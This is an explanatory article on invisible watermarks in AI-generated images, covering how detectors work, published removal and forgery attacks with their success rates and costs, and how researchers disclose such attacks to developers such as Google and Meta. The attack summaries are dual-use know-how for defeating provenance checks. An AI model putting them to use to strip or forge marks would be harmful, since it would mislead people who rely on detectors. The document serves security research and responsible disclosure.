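# Disclosing attacks on AI image watermarks to developers before publication

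## How image watermarks are attacked and what coordinated disclosure is

An invisible watermark is a signal in an image's pixels that people cannot see but a matching program, the detector, can find. Google, OpenAI and other companies put these marks in the pictures their AI image generators produce, so that a person with access to the detector can recognise the pictures as AI-made. Researchers keep finding ways to remove the marks, or to add them to pictures that no generator made. A researcher who finds such an attack must decide whether to tell the developer (the company or group that runs the generator or maintains its watermark) before publishing, and how much detail to include. Computer security specialists have argued over the same choice since at least the early 1990s, and most of the vocabulary of disclosure comes from them.

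### How a watermark works

Suppose a user asks an image generator for a photorealistic picture of a flooded railway station. Before the user receives the picture, a program called an encoder changes the values of many pixels in a pattern too faint to notice. A detector, which engineers train alongside the encoder, scores how strongly that pattern is present and reports a watermark when the score passes a cut-off. It does not need the unmarked original or the user's prompt. If someone sends the picture to a newspaper a month later, the picture desk can upload it to the detector and learn that an AI system made it.

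Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, set out the mathematics behind SynthID, the watermark of Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. Call the image x, the encoder f and the detector g. The engineers look for the pair f and g that minimises

E[ ℓ(g(f(x)), +1) + ℓ(g(x), −1) ], subject to d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε

Here ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer, with +1 standing for "watermarked" and −1 for "not watermarked". The first term penalizes missing the mark in a marked image, the second penalizes finding a mark in a plain one, and E averages over many images. The condition at the end keeps d, the perceptible difference between the plain and marked images, below a limit ε. Engineers also train on images altered by everyday changes such as resizing, compression, rotation or a phone filter, since most images go through several of these before anyone checks them. A stronger mark survives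 more of these changes but is easier to see.

A watermark can also carry a short message, called the payload, that might identify the model that generated an image or the customer who requested it. The version of SynthID that Google offers to partners fits 136 bits into a 512-by-512-pixel image, enough for a serial number but not a caption.

Watermarks are often confused with two other ways of marking images, visible labels and signed metadata. A visible label, such as a logo in the corner, needs no detector, but anybody can crop it off. Signed metadata is a record attached to the image file. The main standard comes from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), and consumers see it under the name Content Credentials. The record can list the tool that made the image and any later edits, and a cryptographic signature reveals tampering. It holds far more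 information than a watermark, but a screenshot doesn't preserve it, whereas a watermark is likely to survive. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) gives that weakness of metadata as the reason the company added SynthID watermarks to images that already carried C2PA records.

### Removal and forgery

A removal attack changes a watermarked image so that the detector no longer finds the watermark, which is a false negative. A forgery attack changes an image that the generator did not make so that the detector attributes it to the generator, which is a false positive.

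These attacks cause different harms. After a removal attack, the image of the flooded station can circulate as a news photograph, and a reader who checks it will find no watermark. How misleading that result is depends on how the developer explains it. OpenAI's tool gives no firm conclusion when it finds nothing. In *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, a help page for the check inside the Gemini app, Google tells users that an image without a SynthID mark was not made by Google's AI, but says further down that heavy alteration can defeat detection. A user who read only the first statement would trust a successfully attacked picture more after checking it than before.

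An attacker can discredit a real photograph by forging a watermark on it. For example, if a resident photographs a flood, someone who wants to deny the flood could add a generator's watermark to the picture, and the detector's result would then support the claim that it is AI-made. Gowal and colleagues describe a related motive, blaming an uninvolved party for an incriminating image. A forged watermark causes a deliberate false positive, a possibility that popular coverage tends to miss. In Engadget's *How to use Google's SynthID AI detection website*, the writer reasons that a tool that only looks for a watermark should eliminate false positives, which may be nearly true of accidental ones.

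Even a correct detection may not show whether AI generated an image or only edited it. As Search Engine Journal's *Google Opens Its SynthID Watermark Detector To The Public* points out, Google's result reads "made or edited", so a real photograph touched up with Google's AI may get the same label as an invented scene.

Detectors can also miss watermarks when no one is attacking them. When Meta previewed a detector for its Muse Image generator in July 2026, Reuters tested it on 40 of the generator's pictures. According to NDTV's *Meta AI Image Detector Fails To Identify Some Of Its Own Cropped*, which carried the Reuters text, the tool verified all 40 originals but missed 22 of them (55%) after the reporters cropped them to between a third and a half of their size. Meta said that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping may destroy the signal. Forty pictures is a small sample, but knowing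 how often ordinary handling destroys a watermark helps in judging how significant an attack is.

### What the attacker can reach

An attack result means little without knowing what the attacker had to work with. Researchers usually distinguish three levels of access.

- **No access to the detector.** The attacker has watermarked pictures and general knowledge, and cannot check whether an alteration worked. Limiting who may use the detector does nothing against an attack that succeeds here.
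- **Queries only**, often called black-box access. The attacker can submit pictures and read the answers but cannot see inside the program. Every answer is a little feedback, so the number of permitted queries matters a great deal.
- **Full knowledge**, or white-box access. The attacker holds the detector's own trained network and can work out, without asking anybody, which small changes would flip its answer.

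Attackers at any of these levels may also have pairs of the same picture with and without the watermark, which Gowal and colleagues say makes attacks significantly simpler. They may also have their own imitation of the detector, which helps because a change that fools the imitation often fools the original too. Some attacks don't use the detector and instead redraw the picture with a different generative model, which may remove the watermark.

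An attacker's access depends on how the developer deploys the watermarking system. If the company keeps the encoder and detector private, outsiders get very little. If it sells watermarking as a service, customers see matched pairs of original and watermarked images. If it publishes the models, every attacker has full knowledge of them, and removal becomes, in the Google team's words, "particularly easy to provoke". The team tested SynthID against stronger attackers than it expected to face, but aimed only to make query-only attacks too expensive to run at scale. It says that perfect security is impossible.

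### Who marks pictures in 2026, and who can check them

Until late 2025, Google let only selected testers and journalists query its SynthID detector directly. Then Kohli and Richardson (2025) announced in *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* that anyone could ask Gemini whether Google's AI had made a picture. OpenAI previewed a public checking page in May 2026 and added access for other companies' software in July. On 7 October 2026, Google opened its SynthID Detector website to everyone.

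The partners in the table below come from Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*, and the remaining companies from Engadget.

| Developer | Invisible watermark | Who can query a detector |
|---|---|---|
| Google | SynthID | Anyone who logs in to SynthID Detector; also through Gemini, Search and Chrome |
| OpenAI | SynthID, alongside C2PA metadata | Anyone, on OpenAI's own page or SynthID Detector; organisations through a software interface |
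| NVIDIA, Kakao | SynthID | Anyone who logs in to SynthID Detector |
| Apple | SynthID | Nobody yet on SynthID Detector; Google says support is coming soon |
| Meta | Content Seal | Anyone, on Meta's web tool |
| Microsoft, Anthropic | Have begun marking AI media | No consumer tool |

According to Engadget's *Google's AI detection website is now available*, Meta's tool reads pictures from the latest Muse Image models but not from Meta's earlier ones.

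The public previously had no access to SynthID Detector, but anyone with a Google, OpenAI or Apple account can now run around ten checks a day. According to Engadget, a Google spokesperson told Ars Technica that the cap is there to stop people from using the detector's answers to find a way to remove the watermark. Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, adds that Google bars bulk queries. A patient attacker could still use many accounts, but the cap at least makes an attack harder.

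Google counted more than 20 billion items marked with SynthID in November 2025. Eleven months later, according to iAfrica's *Google Opens SynthID Detector Globally*, the count was more than 180 billion images and videos. But xAI, Stability and Midjourney are not on Google's partner list, and neither is anyone running a freely downloadable model on a home computer. Pictures from those sources carry no SynthID mark to detect or remove. Attacks on marked images are no longer confined to laboratories. According to EBU Spotlight, a European Broadcasting Union site, internet users have built tools that they claim remove SynthID.

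### How researchers score an attack

Attack success rate is the share of attacked images on which the detector produces the result the attacker wanted. Say a researcher attacks 200 watermarked pictures that the detector recognises. If the detector recognises only 30 of them afterwards, the attack succeeded on 170, a rate of 85%. To measure forgery, the researcher would instead attack 200 camera photographs and count how many the detector then attributes to the generator.

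An attacker could remove every watermark by painting every picture black, so a useful paper reports how much the attack damaged the images as well as how often it removed the watermark. The removal rate also depends on where the developer sets the detector's cut-off, since a stricter detector raises fewer false alarms but is easier to evade. Gowal and colleagues therefore compare watermarks with every detector set to wrongly flag 0.1% of unmarked pictures, or 1,000 in every million.

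Bit accuracy is the fraction of the payload's bits that the detector reads correctly, averaged over the test images. If the railway station image carries the ten bits 1011001110 and the detector reads 1011001010 after mild compression, one bit is wrong and bit accuracy is 90%. If it reads 0011100011 after a removal attack, five bits match and bit accuracy is 50%. Random guessing would do equally well on average, so 50% counts as complete erasure. A figure near zero would not be better for the attacker, because anyone who noticed could flip every bit and recover the message.

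An attack can succeed without lowering bit accuracy all the way to 50%. Some watermarks have no separate detection signal, and the detector counts how many bits match an expected payload. If the payload is 100 bits and the cut-off is 70 matches, an attack that lowers bit accuracy from 99% to 65% defeats the detector, though much of the signal remains. The developer could lower the cut-off to 60. But if the bits of an unmarked image behave like fair coin flips, about 3 in every 100 unmarked images would then reach the cut-off, up from roughly 4 in 100,000. Gowal and colleagues warn that real bits usually do not behave like fair coin flips, and they set SynthID's cut-off using large collections of actual images instead.

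High bit accuracy can also make a watermark seem more reliable than it is. If 99% of bits survive and errors are independent, the chance of reading all 136 bits correctly is 0.99^136, or about 25%. Developers can add redundancy to the payload to correct such errors. SynthID detects the watermark and reads its payload as separate tasks, so a drop in bit accuracy does not by itself mean that its detector has missed the watermark.

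### Three ways to disclose a flaw

A researcher whose attack works has found a flaw, which here means any behaviour of an AI system that breaks its stated purpose or safety claims, whether or not it is a classic security bug. Security specialists have names for the main ways to handle a flaw, and *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* defines them for software. It comes from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a US-government-funded group at Carnegie Mellon University that mediates between people who find software flaws and the companies, or vendors, that must fix them.

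Under **non-disclosure**, everyone who knows of the flaw keeps it private, sometimes under a signed agreement. Under **full disclosure**, the finder publishes everything at once, including a working demonstration, and gives the vendor less than a day's warning or none. Under **coordinated disclosure**, the finder tells the vendor privately first and publishes after an agreed or fixed period. This period, called the embargo, commonly lasts weeks or months in software. If the vendor never answers, the finder may publish anyway when the embargo ends.

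How much to publish is a separate decision from when to publish. CERT/CC uses the term "limited disclosure" for announcing a flaw while withholding the demonstration code or other technical details, and a coordinated disclosure can end in limited or full publication. In watermark research, the withheld material would often be the code, trained models, data and attacked images that accompany a paper.

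The debate over these approaches goes back at least to the nineteenth century, when locksmiths argued over whether to publish the weaknesses of locks. In computing, formal coordination began in November 1988, when the US defence research agency DARPA had CERT/CC set up after the Morris worm, a self-copying program, spread across the early internet. CERT/CC has coordinated disclosures since then. According to recollections gathered in *The Beginning Wasn’t Full-Disclosure*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, people traded flaws in secret before CERT/CC existed, and the Bugtraq mailing list started in 1993 because its founders thought CERT/CC was doing the job badly. These veterans' memories differ on details, though the year Bugtraq started is undisputed. A later list, named Full Disclosure, took over much of Bugtraq's role.

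Supporters of full disclosure argued that customers cannot demand a fix for a flaw they don't know about, and that vendors have little reason to hurry unless customers complain. They added that other people usually find the flaw too, even if it is kept secret. Vendors replied that publishing attack instructions before a fix exists helps unskilled attackers and gives most users nothing they can act on. CERT/CC accepted part of each argument. In its policy as it stood in early 2001, it explained that it would not withhold unfixed flaws indefinitely because others routinely found and published them, often with working attack code, before vendors had had a fair chance to respond.

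The phrase "responsible disclosure" comes from the same years. In 2001 Scott Culp, a security manager at Microsoft, published an essay against full disclosure that called it "information anarchy". The following year Christey and Wysopal drafted a disclosure procedure for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards. They defined "responsible" as recognising a formal, repeatable process for reporting, evaluating, resolving and publishing flaws. Few people understand the word that way, and calling it "responsible" to tell the vendor first implies, without argument, that publishing at once is irresponsible.

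CERT/CC objects that the word "responsible" is vague and draws attention to who is good or bad instead of to dealing with the problem someone has found. In another version of the same page, CERT/CC argues that the goal should be to get a fix to users, which a finder who only informs the vendor may not achieve, however responsible that feels. Microsoft itself later called for replacing "responsible" with "coordinated", and CERT/CC treats the two terms as names for one process.

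Two international standards have since set out much of that process. ISO/IEC 29147, published in 2014 and revised in 2018, covers how vendors should receive reports of flaws from outsiders and publish information about remedies. Its companion, ISO/IEC 30111, covers how vendors should investigate and fix the reported flaws.

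## Whether a removable watermark counts as a security vulnerability

Coordinated disclosure developed around software bugs, so its procedures assume a product with a defect, a vendor who can correct it, and customers who install the correction. A removal attack on a watermark may involve none of these. The attacker alters a picture they already have, without breaking into a computer or stealing data. If the developer's security team does not consider this a security problem, it may close the report without investigating, or a bounty programme may exclude the attack.

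### Three definitions of a vulnerability

ISO/IEC 29147, the standard on receiving vulnerability reports from outsiders, defines a vulnerability broadly. According to *vulnerability disclosure*, an entry on the European standards site StandICT.eu, it is any behaviour or condition of a product or service that violates a security policy, written or unwritten. Attackers may use it to compromise confidentiality (who can read data), integrity (whether data is unaltered), availability (whether the system works when needed), operation, "or some other security property". *ISO/IEC 29147:2018*, an explainer from the American standards institute ANSI, describes a vulnerability as a weakness that permits a security consequence. The wording may change, since Serbia's standards institute, ISS, has listed the standard as due for revision since September 2025.

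CERT/CC uses nearly the same test in its guide to coordinated disclosure, defining a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviours that lets someone violate an explicit or implicit security policy.

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program assigns identifiers to publicly known vulnerabilities so that people can be sure they are discussing the same one. Its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August 2026, give two definitions of a vulnerability. The first requires a weakness that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. The second is CERT/CC's policy test, almost word for word. The definitions are joined by a semicolon, so it is unclear whether a case must satisfy both.

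Stripping the watermark from the generated picture of the flooded railway station leaves confidentiality and availability intact, because nobody has read private data and the detector still runs. Whether it violates integrity is arguable. The picture has lost a record of its origin, but the file belonged to the attacker, and the harm falls on the newspaper that trusts the picture rather than on the developer's systems. ISO's "some other security property" could cover the loss, since the watermark's purpose is to show where a picture came from.

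Whether an attack violates a developer's policy depends on what the developer has promised. If the developer has said that its watermark survives ordinary editing, an attack that leaves the image looking unchanged arguably violates that policy. But Google warns users that heavy alteration can defeat SynthID detection, so an attack that visibly degrades the image does not break a promise.

The CVE rules address the question more directly, advising against treating the ability to bypass "inherently imperfect detection" as a vulnerability. A removal attack fits that description closely, since developers admit that their watermark detectors are imperfect. The rules allow exceptions, for example for a technique that is "fundamentally ineffective" or for a specific vulnerability in one implementation. They also recommend that the organisations assigning identifiers accept a supplier's judgement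 that a vulnerability exists. A developer that calls a removal attack a vulnerability can therefore probably get it an identifier, but a researcher has a weak case if the developer disagrees.

Forging a watermark fits all three definitions better than removing one. A forged mark makes the detector produce a false result about where a picture came from, which resembles a forged signature more than an evaded filter. The CVE advice about imperfect detectors applies less naturally because the attacker causes a false detection rather than evading detection.

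Decisions about whether flaws in machine-learning products count as vulnerabilities have been inconsistent. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) describes two cases that resemble watermark attacks. In 2019 the security firm Skylight Cyber found a way to get malicious programs past Cylance's malware detector. CERT/CC published a vulnerability note about the bypass, but it never received a CVE identifier. A weakness in Proofpoint's email filter did receive one. An outsider could use the filter's scores to build a copy of it, much as a watermark attacker might build an imitation detector. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a proposal for reporting AI flaws, repeats the complaint that the existing system lacks precedents for many machine-learning cases.

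### Extending disclosure to flaws

Cattell, a security researcher, and his co-authors at the AI company Hugging Face think the definition of a vulnerability is too narrow for AI. They propose the term "flaw" for any unexpected model behaviour outside the model's defined intent and scope. The intent is what the developer says the system is for and how well it performs. The scope sets the limits of those claims, including known problems the developer cannot or will not fix within a year. Both would appear on an extended model card, a public document describing the system.

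A definition that requires a flaw to be "unexpected" would, if taken literally, exclude most removal attacks, because developers expect them. Judging a flaw by the system's stated purpose and safety claims avoids that problem.

Cattell and colleagues give several reasons why software disclosure doesn't transfer easily to machine learning. Machine-learning systems are expected to make some mistakes, so a single error proves little. A report that a spam filter missed one email is nearly useless, and even thousands of misses may only call for more training data, but a report of an easy way to evade the filter is valuable. There may be no clear line between an exploited and an unexploited state. A repair can mean retraining the model, redesigning it or redefining its purpose. And since most consumer models run on the developer's servers, users can't tell which version they are using, and outsiders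 can't reproduce a problem after the developer has changed the model.

The Coordinated Flaw Disclosure process uses the model card as the standard for judging a reported flaw. If a watermark developer promised in its card that its detector would recognise 95% of its pictures after someone cropped them to a third of their size, a researcher could dispute this by submitting a set of cropped pictures with the detector's answers. The developer would check that the samples support the report, then decide whether the behaviour contradicts the card. If it rejected the report, the researcher could appeal to an independent panel, which could examine confidential data that the developer did not want to show the researcher. An automated system would store accepted cases and rerun them on later versions, because retraining can bring an old flaw back.

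On those terms, Reuters' test of Meta's detector would have made a strong report. At a promised detection rate of 95%, the detector should miss about two pictures in 40, but Reuters found 22 misses after milder cropping. Meta had made no such promise, however, and its reply that heavy cropping may destroy the signal in effect limits what the detector is meant to handle.

That reply also illustrates the main objection to the proposal, which is that the developer writes the rules. In Cattell and colleagues' sample scope statement, the developer lists a certain kind of adversarial image as a known vulnerability and warns against any use of the model for sensitive applications. A watermark developer could write that determined attackers can remove the mark, which would put every removal paper out of scope. To address this, Cattell and colleagues propose a "common use" clause that would let the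 panel consider reports about a use that many people had adopted, even if the card did not mention it. Newsrooms' reliance on a detector might qualify. The panel could then decide that the problem warrants public disclosure despite being out of scope, and would make sure that its decisions took effect. But the proposal does not set a threshold for "common."

The objection is weaker than it looks because a developer can rule out such a report only by publishing a scope statement that admits the watermark can be removed, and that statement is useful in itself. A picture editor who has read it will not treat a missing mark as proof that a photograph is real.

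Other difficulties are practical. Cattell and colleagues concede that model cards follow no common standard, and that the same model may be vulnerable to a weakness in one application but protected from it in another. They describe the panel as a significant departure from how vendors now assign identifiers to their own products. They assume that developers want to hear about flaws, but acknowledge that some vendors reject a report and then quietly fix the problem. They planned a trial at the DEF CON 32 hacker conference in 2024, where independent adjudicators and vendors would review the reports.

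An embargo is meant to give the developer time for a repair, but a weakness in a watermark may not be repairable, even if it is classified as a flaw.

### A fault in one product or a limit of a whole class

An implementation fault is a flaw in how one company built or deployed its system. For example, the detector might reveal more than it needs to, or an editing feature might mishandle marked images. The developer can fix the fault and keep the watermark. For Proofpoint's filter, the mitigation involved limiting the information the service returned.

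A class-wide limit comes from a feature that all schemes of a kind share, such as the requirement that the mark be too faint to see, so rewriting the code will not remove it. NIST (2022), the US standards agency that runs the National Vulnerability Database, explains that CVE identifiers tie a problem to particular versions of particular software, so they suit class-wide limits badly. NIST does allow that the remedy may be to change or even withdraw a specification instead of changing code. For watermarks, the equivalent would be to replace the scheme or to stop claiming that it resists deliberate removal.

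Trying the attack on other companies' schemes helps show whether it exploits an avoidable mistake or a limit of watermarking in general, but it isn't conclusive, since several schemes can share the same mistake. A mathematical proof of such a limit can cover schemes that nobody has built yet, provided its assumptions hold.

### What the impossibility proofs assume

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, distinguish strong watermarks from weak ones. An attacker with realistic computing power cannot remove a strong watermark without significantly damaging the quality of the output. A weak watermark resists only a specified set of changes. Their theorem rules out strong watermarks for text, images and other generated media under two assumptions:

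- The attacker can judge whether an altered output is as good a response to the prompt as the original was.
- The attacker can make random changes that have a fair chance of preserving quality, and enough such changes can lead from one good output to any other.

If both conditions hold, an efficient attacker can obtain an output of equal or better quality that the detector probably does not recognise. Keeping the detector secret does not help, and the attacker does not need to know which watermark the developer uses.

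For any given secret key, a detector that rarely flags unwatermarked pictures can flag only a small share of the good pictures that could answer a prompt. If the attacker reaches a good picture chosen independently of the key, the detector flags it no more often than it flags an unwatermarked one. In the simpler version of the theorem, the attack succeeds with a probability of about (1 − ε)/2, where ε is the false-positive rate. For a detector that wrongly flags 10% of pictures, that is 45%. With a stronger form of the second assumption, the probability approaches 1 − ε, or 99.9% at the 0.1% false-positive rate Google's researchers used to compare watermarks.

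The theorem guarantees the attacker an equally good picture, but not the same one. That is enough for someone who wants any convincing image of a flooded station, but less useful to someone who needs a particular image unchanged. Zhang and colleagues say that weak watermarks can still trace an exact image, keep AI output out of training data and make misinformation more expensive to produce.

The assumptions are also less certain for pictures than for text. It is plausible that checking quality is easier than generating it, but the paper assumes this without a formal proof. The theorem also doesn't give a practical estimate of how many changes an attacker would need. In tests on two image watermarks, the average probability that an unmarked picture would match the watermark as well as the attacked ones did rose from about 2 in 100,000 to 21% for one scheme, and from 6 in a million to 6% for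 the other. These averages don't show how many individual pictures escaped detection. GPT-4, acting as judge, found only slight losses of quality. The researchers called the image results preliminary, partly because the model they used to alter the pictures was not much weaker than the ones that had made them.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, in *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI*, presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2024, proved a narrower result from a more concrete assumption. They suppose that the watermark changes the pixels by no more than some fixed total distance, Δ. The attacker has only marked pictures, with no access to the detector and no knowledge of the scheme. After their attack, which uses a generative model to redraw the picture, every possible detector obeys

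miss rate ≥ Φ( Φ⁻¹(1 − false-positive rate) − LΔ/σ )

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution of the normal bell curve, σ is the amount of randomness the attack introduces, and L measures how much of the watermark carries over into the form in which the attack processes the picture. The result depends on the ratio LΔ/σ, the strength of the surviving mark relative to the randomness. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, even the best detector misses at least 98% of attacked pictures when the ratio is 1, at least 54% when it is 3, and at least 3% when it is 5. A developer can therefore resist the attack by making the mark stronger, though this also makes it easier to see, and the attacker can respond with more randomness, which changes the picture more.

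The attack removed more than 99% of the marks from three of the four schemes tested. Removing marks made by the fourth, StegaStamp, required altering the images much more heavily, but StegaStamp also noticeably blurs images when it marks them.

A scheme can escape the theorem by making more than small pixel changes. Tree-Ring, a "semantic" watermark, influences the whole generation process, so the marked image shows the same kind of scene as the unmarked one would have but looks visibly different. In the tests by Zhao and colleagues, detectors still recognised at least 99.4% of Tree-Ring images after each attack. The broader theorem in *Watermarks in the Sand* still covers semantic watermarks because it does not depend on how the mark works, but an attacker would have to meet its more demanding assumptions.

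Neither paper tested SynthID or proved that forgery is always possible. SynthID's engineers limit how different marked and unmarked pictures look, not the total pixel distance between them, so how much the second theorem guarantees against SynthID depends on how large its pixel changes are. Both papers allow for a watermark that is hard but not impossible to remove, which is all that Google's team set out to build.

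### What there is to report in hard cases

The easiest case is an attack that depends on one product's feature. If a generator's editing tool mishandles images that carry the generator's own watermark, the researcher can report the feature, the version and the share of images affected. The developer then has something specific to change, as Amazon did with a fault in the watermark of its Titan image generator. Such a fault fits the CVE exception for a vulnerability in an implementation, even though the detector it undermines is imperfect. Proof that some other attack would always succeed doesn't justify ignoring the fault, because closing an easy route still makes misuse harder.

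When an attack works on every watermarking scheme, a report that only announces that removal is possible is of little use to a developer. A useful report includes how much the attack costs, how much access it needs, how good the images look afterwards, and how each deployed watermark performs at a stated false-positive rate. The developer may learn that an attack it considered too expensive now costs very little. It may have no patch to offer, but it can correct its public claims and may choose a different kind of watermark for its next model.

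Such an attack does not seem to meet the other CVE exception, for techniques shown to be "fundamentally ineffective", when the watermark survives everyday handling and most people who share a picture never try to remove it. The description would be fair if the developer had marketed the watermark as able to resist determined attackers.

If an attacker can forge a watermark, a positive result no longer shows that the developer's AI made or edited the picture, which is the claim that matters most to someone accused of faking a photograph. A report to the developer should show how often the detector accepts forged marks and what access the forger needed. The developer may be able to fix the problem if the attack relies on a leaked key or a carelessly designed feature. An attack that works across watermarking schemes may reflect a more general limit, but the developer still can't dismiss the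 report by citing theorems about watermark removal.

Ambiguous results should be treated separately. If readers take Google's "made or edited" label on a retouched photograph to mean that the scene is invented, the watermark has worked as designed, and the report should be about the explanation that accompanies the result.

An ordinary edit that erases a watermark matters even if nobody is attacking it, but a single failure shows little. The developer needs a failure rate over a varied sample, along with the size of the crop or the strength of the compression, so that the rate can be compared with what it has promised. Even without a promise, the result may show that the detector is unsuitable for the way people share pictures. There is little to keep secret, because people crop pictures every day, and a warning could help those who rely on the detector.

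Since August 2026 users have been able to generate pictures, videos and music in Gemini without the small visible sparkle that Google used to add. Bonk (2026) reported in *Google Will Now Allow Users To Remove Visible Watermarks From AI Content* that the invisible SynthID mark would stay. Shivam (2026) added in *Google now lets users remove visible watermarks from Gemini creations* that the C2PA metadata stays too, and that Josh Woodward, a Google vice-president, had called the option one of the changes users requested most. The setting affects only new files. Google still applies the visible mark automatically in India, South Korea and Vietnam, according to Tom's Guide's *Google Gemini just made it easy to remove watermarks from AI images*.

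Removing the sparkle through Google's setting is not an attack. The CVE rules advise against treating a well-documented change of settings by an authorised user as a vulnerability, and the option does what Google says it does. It would be a reportable flaw if the setting also removed the invisible mark, or if it worked in a country where the law requires a visible one. People can reasonably object to the policy, but they can do so publicly. The option does make a SynthID removal attack more serious, because casual viewers who would once have seen the sparkle may now have only the invisible mark and the metadata, which they must think to check. The effect is modest, since people could already crop the sparkle out.

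## Whom to notify and what to send them

A report of a watermark attack is most useful to someone who can change the watermark, the detector or the public claims about them. For a commercial image generator, that is normally the company that runs it. Deciding whom to notify is harder when several companies share a watermark, when a watermark exists only in academic papers, or when anyone can download the generator and run it without adding a watermark.

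### Attacks that affect several companies

The clearest recent example comes from speech watermarks, which raise the same question. In *ScrambleMark*, Ma, Ding and colleagues (2026) attacked the inaudible marks that three companies hide in recordings. Google adds SynthID to speech that its own models generate. Resemble AI and TrustedAudio mark recordings that customers upload, so customers can prove ownership or trace a leak.

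The detectors look for a pattern spread consistently through a recording, and the attack breaks the consistency without erasing the pattern. The attacker needs one marked recording and does not need the detector's output. In one test with 30 recordings from each company, Google's detector missed 27 of the attacked recordings and the other two detectors each missed all 30. Student listeners rated the quality of the attacked recordings 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.1 to 1.7 for three earlier attacks that also evaded the detectors.

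The researchers also put ten watermarks into the same recordings, the three commercial ones and seven from academic papers. In 90% to 95% of cases, all ten detectors missed the attacked recording. A company told only about the attack might have responded by adding a competitor's watermark to its own, but this result suggests that would achieve little. TrustedAudio gives detection results only to logged-in account holders, which makes it hard for attackers to test their attempts, so it also needed to know that this attack requires no such testing.

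Before publishing, Ma and colleagues told every affected vendor about the attack. They sent technical details and material for verifying it, and supplied the source code to those who asked. All the vendors acknowledged the reports, and Google confirmed that the researchers could make the issue public. This was good practice, but the researchers give no dates, so a reader can't tell how long the vendors had. The acknowledgements also don't show that anyone reproduced the attack, and Google's consent to publication doesn't mean that it accepted the attack as a vulnerability.

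Google DeepMind maintains the SynthID watermark, so it is the obvious first recipient of a report, but OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao also use the watermark. An attack that works on Google's pictures may fail on OpenAI's if the two companies apply the mark at different strengths or to pictures of different sizes, so a researcher has to test each company's pictures. According to Google's help page, Gemini recognises only content from Google's own tools, whereas the SynthID Detector website also detects the mark in the partners' pictures.

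Telling every company at once makes a leak more likely, and four companies may want four different publication dates. But if only Google gets the report, its partners depend on Google to pass it on and may first hear of the problem from a journalist. One compromise is to send all of them the same short notice on the same day, naming the affected product, the effect and the planned publication date, and to send the technical details only to the people who could repair the watermark. The researcher should also ask Google which partners it intends to inform, since some may not have announced that they use SynthID.

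A coordinator such as CERT/CC can find the right contacts, keep several companies to one schedule and press a company that does not answer. It may also take a case that the CVE system would turn away, as CERT/CC did with the Cylance bypass. But a coordinator mostly adds a step when the attack affects only one company and its security team replies to email.

### Watermarks that exist only in papers

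*Black-Box Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models* (Müller, Lukovnikov and colleagues, 2024) describes attacks on two academic schemes, Tree-Ring and Gaussian Shading. Tree-Ring is the semantic watermark that survived the attacks by Zhao and colleagues. Gaussian Shading works in a similar way but can also carry a code that identifies the customer who requested the picture. The attacker needs a single marked picture and any freely available generator, even one unrelated to the target. The attacks work because different generators represent pictures similarly enough that a mark copied with one can be detected with another.

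The researchers used their attacks to put marks on real photographs, to generate new pictures that carried somebody else's mark, and to remove marks. With the cut-off set to allow one false alarm in a million, the Gaussian Shading detector accepted at least 95% of the marked photographs on all four generators tested. It also attributed them to the customer whose picture the attacker had copied, out of a simulated pool of 100,000. With a much looser cut-off of one false alarm in a hundred, Tree-Ring's detector accepted between 84% and 100% of the forgeries on three generators but only 23% on the fourth, FLUX.1. After the removal attacks, the detectors found no Gaussian Shading marks and at most 14% of Tree-Ring marks.

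No commercial generator was known to use either scheme at the time, so no company had customers to protect from the attacks. The people who could act were the schemes' designers and anyone thinking of adopting their work, and publication reaches most of them. Müller and colleagues released their code with the paper and suggested using the attacks to audit semantic watermarks. In June 2025, when the team presented the work at a computer vision conference, Ruhr University Bochum's *Security vulnerability in AI image recognition* announced that no effective defences existed. By January 2026, *SemBind* (2026) offered a defence against these forgeries. Publication also helped attackers. According to *SemBind*, Jain and colleagues produced a faster version of the attack in 2025, although it gives worse pictures and succeeds less often.

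Writing to the designers before publishing is still worthwhile, partly because they can catch mistakes. Müller and colleagues describe one involving Gaussian Shading. The designers' code draws new random values for every picture, but their paper did not explain this step clearly, and later researchers reused the same values across pictures. That made the scheme vulnerable to attacks that learn a common pattern from many marked pictures, which fail when the scheme is set up properly. An email to the designers might have cleared this up before the results were published.

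Designers may also know who uses their scheme. An outsider cannot tell from a picture whether it carries an invisible watermark, or which one, unless the company that generated it has said so. If the designers say a company has licensed or is testing the scheme, that company should get the report too.

### Generators that anyone can download

Some developers publish their generators so that people can run them on their own computers. Müller and colleagues list Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, among the platforms that use watermarks or have promised to, and cite its software for running the freely downloadable generator Stable Diffusion XL. Anyone who runs such software can skip the step that adds the watermark, so they don't need an attack to get unmarked images. Reporting a removal attack to the software's maintainers therefore gives them little to act on.

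Other findings about the same software do deserve a report:

- If the program skips the mark without telling the user, people who believe that they are labelling their pictures are not. The maintainers can fix that in the next release.
- If outsiders can add the mark to camera photographs, the maintainers should warn anyone who relies on the detector.
- If a company runs the open generator as a web service and adds the mark on its own servers, its customers cannot skip the step. A removal attack matters to that company, and the report should go there instead of to the people who published the model.

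Some designers train the generator itself to mark everything it produces, which takes more effort to undo than a separate marking step. They would learn something new from an attack that undoes it with little effort, although a user who has the whole model will always have more options than a customer of a web service.

### Publishing without telling anyone

In *Hide&Seek*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a removal attack that changes only the parts of a picture that matter most to the watermark, and tested it on published schemes. One version lowered the detection rate to zero for HiDDeN and to 3% for Stable Signature. StegaStamp, which had also resisted earlier attacks better than most, resisted this one best, and its detector still recognised 52% of the attacked pictures. Attacking a hundred pictures cost between $1 and $1.50 in rented computing.

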